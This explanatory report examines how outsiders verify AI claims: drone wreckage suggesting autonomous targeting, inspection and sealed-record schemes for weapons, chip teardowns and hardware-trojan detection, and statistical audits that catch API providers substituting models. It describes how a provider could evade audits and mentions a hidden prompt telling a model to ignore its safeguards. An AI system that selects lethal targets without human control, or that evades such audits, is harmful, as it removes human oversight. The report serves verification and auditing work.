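All of the examiners were from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless and in persuading other governments to tighten controls on chips. It is also testing its own self-targeting weapons. This doesn't make the findings false, and Ukrainian investigators have far better access to the wrecks than anyone else, but it is a reason to ask which findings others have confirmed.

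Officials showed New York Times reporters the debris of two other drones, which had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computer modules inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. Nvidia has no stake in Ukraine's account and some reason to wish it weren't true. Its confirmation doesn't cover the software, or the drone that killed the three civilians, whose wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article, as Meduza points out.

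It isn't entirely clear which drone the readable data came from. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", which could mean the fatal drone or another in its group. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. If the code came from a neighbouring drone, the conclusion about the fatal one depends on the further assumption that the group ran the same software, which is reasonable for drones launched together. An independent examiner would want a copy of the data from each module and a record of who had held the module since the crash.

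Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. It also reports Ukraine's claim that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. An antenna might have broken off one burnt wreck, but breakage is a much less plausible explanation when several drones have no antenna, including some that landed nearly whole.

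*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a person making the final choice of target. They were probably not the first such deaths in the war. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous drones to the front in 2024. His evidence is weaker in one respect, because a supplier of drone technology benefits from a reputation for lethal products.

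#### Who bought the computer

It is easy to establish where the module came from but hard to trace how it reached Russia. Nvidia told the New York Times that it sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and startups in many countries, though not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. The company also said it cannot track where each device goes after it is sold, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

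Markings can sometimes narrow down a part's origin. On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Insider reports that the Jetson's markings date its manufacture to March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. The date rules out stock from before the restrictions, but it doesn't identify a buyer. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Investigators may learn little more than that about a cheap product with thousands of ordinary customers.

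### Two drones with similar computers and a human link

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of the V2U, another Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as calling the drone's key feature its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Its computer, like the Molniya's, is built around a Jetson Orin. According to the news site DroneXL, the V2U also compares live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so it depends less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine can jam.

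But the V2U also contains a mobile network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. DroneXL reports that the modem supports first-person view, in which a pilot steers by live video, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes the link as two-way. A person could therefore have controlled the drone wherever it had a signal. Ukrainian intelligence also made a weaker claim in its database than in its announcement. According to SMG Conferences, the database entry on the V2U reads "automatic targeting possible".

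The hardware supports only that more modest wording. A wrecked V2U would have the same parts whether or not a pilot controlled the attack. To tell which happened, examiners would need the computer's logs, or perhaps the phone company's records of whether the modem was connected at the time. Investigators might be able to get those records, since the SIM card was Ukrainian.

The Lancet-3 is an older Russian drone, and the evidence that it chooses targets is weaker. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, identifies its components from photographs and information that others had put online. They include a Jetson TX2, another of Nvidia's small AI computers. Two soldiers operate the drone, and a ground operator controls it after a catapult launch.

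Faragasso writes that the Lancet-3 "reportedly" can identify and attack targets autonomously, citing a magazine article. He also writes that the computer could help the drone recognise possible targets and pass the information to its operator, which would leave a person in charge. The teardown evidence fits both accounts equally well.

The case that the Molniya chose its own target is stronger, because the examiners found no link through which a pilot could have intervened and they report reading the code that defined its targets. Without that code, the Molniya would be hard to distinguish from a weapon programmed with coordinates and a good set of maps. The examiners could read it partly by luck, because Russia had left the storage unencrypted. If the storage had been encrypted, investigators would have had little more than the suspicion that commanders formed from the hardware and the missing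 antennas.

### Inspections and sealed records

Other proposals would have the operator supply evidence, so investigators don't have to rely on what survives a crash. They assume a treaty that requires human control over the use of force, and governments willing to open parts of their weapons to inspection or keep records that others can check.

Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting weapons before use. Inspectors would examine only the parts that matter, which he calls verification zones, so that governments don't have to reveal all their software. The system that releases a weapon would be one such zone. Everything secret stays in quarantine zones, which inspectors never open and must assume could contain AI. Inspectors then trace which parts can send instructions to the weapon-release system. They can verify that a person controls the use of force if instructions can come only from a part they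 have examined and that part leads back to a human source, but not if a quarantine zone can send any.

In a simpler version, inspectors examine only the hardware. They check whether the weapon-release system contains an AI chip and whether it is physically separated from any other part that does. Mittelsteadt describes this as a blunt method, best used as a first pass to decide which weapons to inspect more closely.

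The method is weakest for small drones, like those in the Ukrainian wreckage, because they may manage with ordinary processors. He makes a fair case that it would work better on large, expensive weapons, whose owners would want the fastest chips available. AI chips are also hard to recognise because there are so many kinds. Inspecting the software would require governments to redesign most existing weapons, which are too interconnected to divide neatly into open and secret zones.

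Neither kind of inspection shows what happened in a particular attack. An operator could change a weapon's software the day after inspectors leave. To detect such changes, Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with the hash from a later inspection. That requires the government to let inspectors back in and show them the weapons it actually uses.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option. A weapon that already tracks and prioritises targets might need only a software switch to start attacking without permission. They propose checking each attack afterwards from records made at the time, in these steps:

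1. The control station records the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the attack command. They call it a "glass box" because anyone may know how its hardware and software work.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
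4. International inspectors periodically collect the hashes, while the government keeps the records themselves.
5. If somebody questions an attack, the government hands over the record, and the inspectors check that it still produces the stored hash.

Because the hash is already stored, a government couldn't edit the video later undetected. The times also matter, because a command recorded after the weapon fired cannot have caused the firing. The identifier stored on the weapon shows that it was in contact with that control station. Stolen hashes would give an enemy no useful information.

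In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggested that inspectors could ask for records some months after an attack, when the records no longer have military value. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than there could have been operators. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

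A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it. A government could have staged the scene beforehand, with an officer pressing a button that did nothing. The check on timing makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A genuine record could also show an operator approving the machine's suggestions every two seconds. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept that as human control, because they require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. He regards political will as the main obstacle, and more than a decade after the first proposal he was still calling for the glass boxes to be developed and tested.

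A drone that destroys itself in the attack would lose the box on board, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the control station immediately before it strikes, and that the station store both hashes. Jamming could interrupt that transmission even when a person had chosen the target, so an incomplete record wouldn't prove a violation. But a drone built with no link to its operator could never send the data, so under a treaty of this kind examiners of a wreck like the Molniya's could report a breach without reading its code.

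## What does taking an AI chip apart reveal about its origin?

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two unexploded Russian drones were its own. Companies under export restrictions have less reason to help identify who manufactured their chips, so laboratories open the chips and examine the silicon dies inside. Much of this work has concerned Huawei, whose Ascend processors are among China's leading AI chips. Since 2020 the United States has tried to stop factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei, so it matters which factory made each die.

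### What a chip laboratory does

A processor comes in a sealed package, which may hold dies from several companies. Analysts X-ray the package to see how it is arranged inside, then remove the packaging and photograph each die from above. The photographs show the large blocks, such as processor cores and areas of memory, which the analysts can compare with the blocks on earlier chips.

Analysts also read any marks on the parts inside. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor. One version contained memory dies with a Samsung mark. Another had a memory package from the Chinese company CXMT, with a date code for week 45 of 2025.

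Weapons investigators know from counterfeit parts that labels are easy to fake, but the structure of a chip's silicon is much harder to fake because it depends on the factory's equipment and methods. Each manufacturing process leaves characteristic distances between features that repeat millions of times across a die. Analysts cut thin slices through the chip and measure those distances under an electron microscope. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that has long led this business, lists the measurements in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, including the spacing of the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry current), of the gates that switch the current on and off, and of the metal wires in each layer above.

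The analysts then compare these measurements with those of chips from known factories. Names such as "7-nanometre" are little help, because they no longer give the size of any particular feature. If a laboratory has never opened a chip made with the same process, it can conclude only that the new chip matches nothing in its collection.

### The TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then widely regarded as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company. It found that TSMC had made one of the dies in the package. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the news came out in October 2024, according to The Japan Times. That account relies on unnamed sources, but TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die.

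The die alone did not show that anyone had broken the rules, because Huawei could have been using up old stock. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers until the restrictions of 2020, when TSMC stopped taking its new orders (Fortune, 2024).

TSMC's order records made that explanation much less likely. DatacenterDynamics, citing Reuters, reported that the die matched chips ordered by a different customer, the Chinese designer Sophgo. Such a match is possible because a factory makes each die from one customer's layout. An outsider with only the Huawei processor could have recognised TSMC's manufacturing process, but could not have traced the die to Sophgo without also opening a Sophgo product that contained the same die.

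TSMC had sent Sophgo hundreds of thousands of chips before it suspended shipments to the company. Nobody has shown by teardown that all of those chips went into Huawei processors.

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove there was none, according to Evertiq. The match links the dies to an order without identifying everyone who handled them between TSMC's factory and Huawei's assembly line. A sale through an intermediary would fit both the match and a literal reading of Sophgo's denial.

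At first TSMC was reportedly not the focus of the US investigation, since it had raised the alarm itself. By April 2025 it faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) notes that such a penalty would be rare. In 2023 the US fined Seagate $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the matter might end. No penalty or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

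TSMC has acknowledged that it can't fully police its customers. Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC's annual report gave "no assurance" against compliance problems, and that the company's chips often end up in third parties' products. For instance, phone makers buy TSMC-made chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek.

Under a US rule from November 2026, factories can no longer assume that a chip performs as the customer's specifications indicate. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that TSMC's Chinese customers have to prove that their designs comply. The rule should make it harder to pass off a powerful AI chip as a less powerful one. It does less to stop a buyer from reselling a chip whose specifications are accurate.

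### When did Huawei get the parts in the 910C?

TechInsights next examined the 910C, the successor to the 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported on 3 October that the laboratory had found foreign parts in multiple samples: processor dies made by TSMC and other components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The samples also contained an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly.

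This would refute a claim that every 910C is an all-Chinese product, but it doesn't show that Huawei was still obtaining TSMC dies in 2025. TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo about a year before the report, and dies can be stored for years before being packaged. The older memory is only weak evidence of a stockpile, because manufacturers keep selling older types after introducing new ones.

Date codes could narrow down when a chip was made, as they did for missiles. The CXMT memory in the Kirin 9030 dates from the week of 3 November 2025, so Huawei must have finished that unit later. But the marks on a bare die usually identify its design, which a factory may produce for years, so the die in a new package could be years old.

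A part's type also gives only a rough idea of when it was made. Ahmad and Wagner describe the Samsung memory in the Kirin as current memory, not older stock, because Samsung has produced that type in volume since 2022. That reasoning rules out memory from before 2022, but Huawei or a supplier could have stored it at any time in the more than three years since.

The teardowns also can't establish what share of 910C processors contain TSMC dies. Suppose a laboratory opened five randomly chosen processors and found TSMC dies in all of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share could still be as low as 55%. Real samples aren't random, since laboratories open whatever they can obtain, and several units may come from one production batch. Anyone using teardowns to estimate how many AI chips China can make for itself has to allow for this uncertainty.

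### How measurements identify a factory

The Kirin 9030 is a phone chip, but its teardown is useful here because SemiAnalysis published many of the measurements. Observers had argued for months about how the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making the chip. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, the newest version of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class technology. TechInsights made that conclusion public but limited the detailed figures to subscribers.

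SemiAnalysis reported the same process in June 2026. It also opened a cheap phone chip for comparison, MediaTek's Helio G99, which TSMC makes with its N6 process. The table compares both processes with N+2, SMIC's previous process. Some figures for N+2 and N6 follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| Feature | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
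| Distance between gates | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic unit of layout | 228 nm | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between wires, lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Distance between wires, fourth metal layer | 44 nm | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
| Ratio of second-layer wires to gates | 3:2 | 3:2 | 1:1 |

No row is conclusive on its own. The distance between gates is the same in the Kirin as in TSMC's N6. The 3:2 ratio differs from N6 and matches SMIC's earlier process, but TSMC has used that ratio in other processes. The combination is much stronger evidence, especially as the two thickest layers of wiring at the top of the chip also have exactly the same spacing as in N+2. Matches with an earlier process are informative because factories tend to keep what already works when they develop a new one.

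SemiAnalysis's headline was that the Kirin's 32.5 nm wire spacing is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. Ahmad and Wagner call their own headline true but incomplete, since it concerns a single layer of wiring. They put the Kirin's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5% more than the 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. They calculated both figures from the dimensions of two common kinds of cell, so these are estimates of the density each process can achieve, not counts of the transistors on either chip.

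Dimensions also don't show how well a chip runs. Apple's low-power core did 20% more work on integer calculations than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin, while drawing 1 watt compared with the Huawei core's 4.5 watts.

The finest measurements come from a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner advise readers to treat the absolute numbers as approximate. At one point the analysts thought they were looking at graphics circuits with an unusual layout, but a test of the chemical elements present showed that the cut had landed on an adjacent block of memory.

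Some conclusions about how a chip was made also depend on information from outside the laboratory. SMIC is generally understood to work without extreme-ultraviolet machines, the advanced equipment for printing circuits that export controls keep from China. The cross-sections suggest how many rounds of patterning produced a layer, but Ahmad and Wagner say they can't tell from these what wavelength of light was used. The conclusion that SMIC did not use those machines therefore relies partly on knowing what equipment it could buy.

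Both firms sell teardowns, and SemiAnalysis used this one to advertise its new laboratory and criticise TechInsights. SemiAnalysis would have gained from catching its rival in an error, so their agreement on N+3 is somewhat reassuring. But SemiAnalysis published six months later, when TechInsights' answer was already known, so its test was not blind.

### Testing a chip while it runs

Some claims about a chip are easier to check by switching it on. SemiAnalysis did this with the Ascend 950PR, a more recent Huawei processor. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that the 950PR name covers many variants with different core counts and amounts of memory. Many dies and memory stacks fall short of the target specification, so Huawei sorts them by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. A figure advertised for the best variant may be wrong for the unit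 a customer receives.

The tested unit had 28 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 128 GiB of memory. One test timed repeated fetches from memory, each depending on the last, while more and more copies of the task ran at once. A fetch took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies and 182 with 56. With 64 copies it jumped to 391, as one would expect if the extra copies had to wait for a second turn. This points to 56 vector cores, which handle other arithmetic. The chip has two of these for every cube core, so the result agrees with the stated 28.

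Another test timed fetches from each core separately, without destroying the processor. The cores fell into two groups by timing, which matched the chip's two dies.

A timing test finds only the cores that software can use. Any faulty cores that Huawei had switched off would appear in a photograph of the die but not in the timings. Shan and Patel also suspect that some of the listed variants are simulated or exist only for testing, so a name reported by software is weak evidence of what the hardware is.

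A tester can check a chip's advertised speed by timing a calculation with a known number of operations. If the chip reaches that speed, the test confirms the figure for that unit and that kind of calculation. A slower result is harder to interpret, because the tester's code may be at fault rather than the chip. A fair test would need software written for the processor by people who know it well, and for Huawei's chips that often means Huawei or its partners.

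### Looking for circuits that somebody changed

A genuine chip from the expected factory could still contain a circuit that its designer didn't intend. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well examiners could find such circuits by comparing four chips with their design files. Each chip was made with a different manufacturing process, ranging from 90 nm to 28 nm.

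Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team altered chips' design files so that they no longer matched the silicon, because the researchers couldn't alter finished chips. The other team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. It removed material from the back of each chip and took thousands of electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the files, one standard cell at a time.

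Each chip had ten changes. In four places the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler, which imitated an added circuit. In the other six, the chip and the file showed different working cells. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
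| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Untouched cells flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software wrongly flagged only about one in 4,000 of that chip's cells, but real changes were so rare that only 7 of the 367 flagged cells had been changed. That many false alarms is tolerable if a person rechecks every flagged cell, but rechecking would not catch the three missed changes because the software never flagged them.

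Dirt caused some of the errors. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected cleaner rooms and better microscopes to help.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images to test whether better methods would be enough. Their software found every replaced cell on all four chips, although it also flagged more than 5,000 untouched cells on the 65 nm chip. But they found that some cells with different functions look identical or nearly identical in such images, and that these pairs are most common on the 28 nm chip. The 2023 changes were at random positions, whereas a saboteur could choose changes that are hard to see, so a clean result makes tampering less likely without ruling it out. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the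 look-alike cells, and they expect this to have little effect on size or speed.

Modern AI processors would also take much longer to examine. The microscope took about 36 hours to cover slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so photographing all of it at the same pace would take more than seven months of continuous work, and its features are finer than those of the 28 nm chip. Faster microscopes would shorten this, but an outsider would probably have to choose which areas to inspect.

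The more serious obstacle for outsiders is that the method needs the original design files. Puschner and colleagues had them because a team member had designed the chips. They also assumed that the original design was trustworthy and that any tampering happened in the factory or in transit. A company can use the method to check its supplier, but someone who buys an Ascend processor and doesn't trust Huawei has no files to compare it with.

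A buyer could open several copies of a Huawei processor and look for one that differs from the others. But a hidden circuit present in every copy would look like part of the design. Even comparing the chips with Huawei's design files wouldn't reveal the circuit if Huawei had put it there itself, because the files would contain it too.

### Why the silicon reveals little about the model

A processor's core count and memory limit how fast it can calculate and how large a model it can hold. Within those limits, the same circuits multiply matrices for any model, regardless of who developed it.

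The processor copies the model's weights from storage elsewhere in the server into its high-bandwidth memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The weights are therefore gone by the time a laboratory cuts open the package. The code that revealed the Russian drones' targets likewise came from the computers' storage rather than the processor die.

A developer might announce that it trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. A teardown could contradict this if the developer named the processor and every unit of that type contained a TSMC die. If the dies were Chinese, the teardown still couldn't show that the developer had trained the model on those processors, or that it had used no others.

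Published software adds a little evidence. On 30 September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend processors. The release shows that DeepSeek has prepared its software for those chips, but not that it trained any particular model on them. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, perhaps even 2027.

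## Can outsiders tell which model is behind an interface?

Outsiders can learn little from the hardware, so they usually have to identify a model from its answers. Most businesses use a large language model through an API, an interface that takes requests from their software and returns text. The provider, the company running the API, names a model and charges for it but may serve a different one.

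If a provider secretly replaced the advertised model, the usual motive would be to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could substitute a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Using 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones halves the memory they need and often makes the model faster, with nearly the same answer quality. A provider might also send requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded, without meaning to cheat anyone.

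Customers have little chance of noticing when a provider substitutes a different model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only a fixed interface and none of the provider's internal logs. The provider may also use the other model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this partial substitution and notes that no single answer reveals it.

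Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, as users of the anonymous Ox Alpha found. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually named their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or whether they were quantised less than 5% of the time. The researchers' check also gave wrong results when a hidden instruction told the model to claim another identity, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

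### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently every time. An outsider can allow for this by collecting many answers from a service and many from a trusted copy of the expected model, then testing whether a single model could plausibly have produced both sets. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

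Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. Their test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then combines the averages into a distance:

distance = (average matches within the service's answers) + (average matches within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

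Suppose two answers from the service match in 15 positions on average, two from the copy match in 12, and an answer from the service matches one from the copy in 10. The distance is then 15 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 7. If the service and the copy were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce some distance, so the auditor needs to know how much. One way to find out is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating the process many times. If only one random split in a hundred gives a distance at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

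Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions.

In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 commercial services from nine providers, all offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The researchers allowed for two common levels of numerical precision, so a service wouldn't fail merely for using the lower one.

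Some of the 11 services that failed may still have been running the right model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as those weights were from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But its answers were also unusually alike. When asked to continue a passage about a book, it named the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference copy's samples varied. A changed setting could cause that even if the model was the same.

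A pass is not conclusive either. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its Llama services passed every test, perhaps because the change was too slight to detect. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded Together, and says that no audited provider saw the research before publication.

### How a provider could escape detection

Cai and colleagues examined what happens if the provider tries to avoid being caught. It might choose a quantised version that behaves almost like the original, or mix the substitute's answers with genuine ones. It might recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. It might also withhold information that auditors need, especially log probabilities, which record how likely each word was according to the model. The researchers tested or assessed several ways of checking a service:

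| Method | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who it is | A model from another family, if nobody has told it to lie | Differences in size or quantisation |
| Software trained to recognise writing style | Different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | Quantised versions, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Standard benchmark questions | A clearly weaker model | Quantised versions, and providers that recognise the questions |
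| Model equality testing | Some substitutes that answer every request | Mixtures in which only a fifth of the answers come from a quantised substitute |
| Comparing log probabilities | Even quantised versions and minor updates | Providers that don't supply them, and models with no trusted copy |

Benchmarks were poor at identifying the model behind an interface because quantisation barely changed the scores. On one widely used exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. A provider that kept its randomness setting secret could also blame a low score on that setting.

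Model equality testing detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised version. Gao and colleagues had found that it detected similar changes much more often, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the models and the set-up. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method then available worked reliably against a determined provider. They thought the most robust solution was hardware that attests to what it is running, but providers would have to install it.

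#### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing also sends each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that queries the service only once per prompt. They took the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, so that the audit would look like ordinary traffic. The test works as follows:

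1. The auditor sends the service 100 different prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the trusted copy on the same prompts and generates 100 answers to each.
3. For every word in an answer, the auditor finds its place in the trusted copy's ranking of possible next words, then averages the logarithms of those places. An answer full of unlikely words gets a high score.
4. The auditor notes where the service's answer falls among the copy's 100 scores for that prompt. Above 70 of them, for example, its rank is 0.70.

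If the service is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere on the scale, so about ten of the 100 ranks should land in each tenth. If the ranks bunch together, the service's answers are either more or less predictable than that model's would be.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well the test detects mixing by averaging its power over every proportion of substituted answers, from none to all. The test averaged 39% against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 21% for model equality testing with the same number of queries. Against a 4-bit Llama model, the averages were 64% and 63%. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the test averaged 5%, no better than the false-positive rate the researchers chose.

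The test was much better at detecting a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards, with averages of at least 86%. It therefore seems useful for detecting large changes and heavy quantisation, but not the mild quantisation that a careful provider might prefer. The researchers had not tried it against a provider that knew the method. Ordinary-looking prompts help only if nothing else about the auditor's account stands out.

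### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Honest providers can produce different answers from the same weights. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness. Over 100 questions, the text from commercial services still never exactly matched the text from the researchers' own copies of the models.

Part of the explanation is how processors round numbers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe how results vary with the hardware, the software, and even the other customers' requests that the server is handling at the same moment. A tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

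Statistical tests can tolerate much of this variation. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of Nvidia processor, their test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the intended 5%. Formatting can affect the results more. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

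Other mismatches come from faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The problem went undetected for weeks. It was not the result of Anthropic trying to save money.

A more common difficulty is that providers choose how much randomness to allow, whether to discourage repetition, and what default instructions to add, usually without documenting these settings. For one model in the API-TAIL research, even the developer's own service used a setting that discourages repetition. Auditors who didn't allow for this would have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model.

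An auditor can allow for such choices by raising the threshold for a mismatch, but this makes real substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* evaluated adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test, adjusted to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. With short answers and 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

Their own test separates changes that affect all the answers from changes that affect only a few. The auditor runs each answer through the trusted copy and calculates

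z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how improbable the answer's words were. The auditor then finds the randomness setting that brings the scores as close to zero as possible overall. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer together. Answers from a substitute tend to remain unusual, so the auditor counts those that still score above 3 and compares the count with what legitimate settings produce.

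With 200 requests, this test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request. It flagged each of 26 apparently honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers classed those services as honest mainly from the providers' own descriptions, so they couldn't rule out undisclosed substitution.

The test could also miss a substitute model entirely. Under ordinary conditions, it detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when that model's answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. The provider's settings can therefore affect detection as much as the model does.

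### Resellers of closed models

All the tests that use a trusted copy work best for open-weight models, which an auditor can run independently. Nobody outside the developer can run a closed model such as GPT-5 independently, but if a reseller claims to offer one, an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. These resellers offer access to closed models without documenting where they get it, often in countries that the developers don't serve. The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They chose three popular ones and tested eight models from each, making 24 endpoints. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one service.)

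Researchers sent a set of prompts to each of 24 endpoints and compared the answers with a database of known models. For 11 of them, the closest match was a model other than the advertised one. Two services advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. Another offered GPT-4o-mini at 1.09 times the official price, and its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B.

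Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% rate, it would be expected to wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 genuine endpoints, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11. But that rate comes from only three genuine endpoints, and the method might wrongly flag more when a reseller adds its own instructions.

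Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that switch, so some of these mismatches may be identification errors or careless routing. The researchers treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not proof, and make no claim about the operators' intentions.

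The opposite problem appeared with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answers from all three resellers matched the right model, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% on theirs. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have disabled or shortened the model's reasoning to save money.

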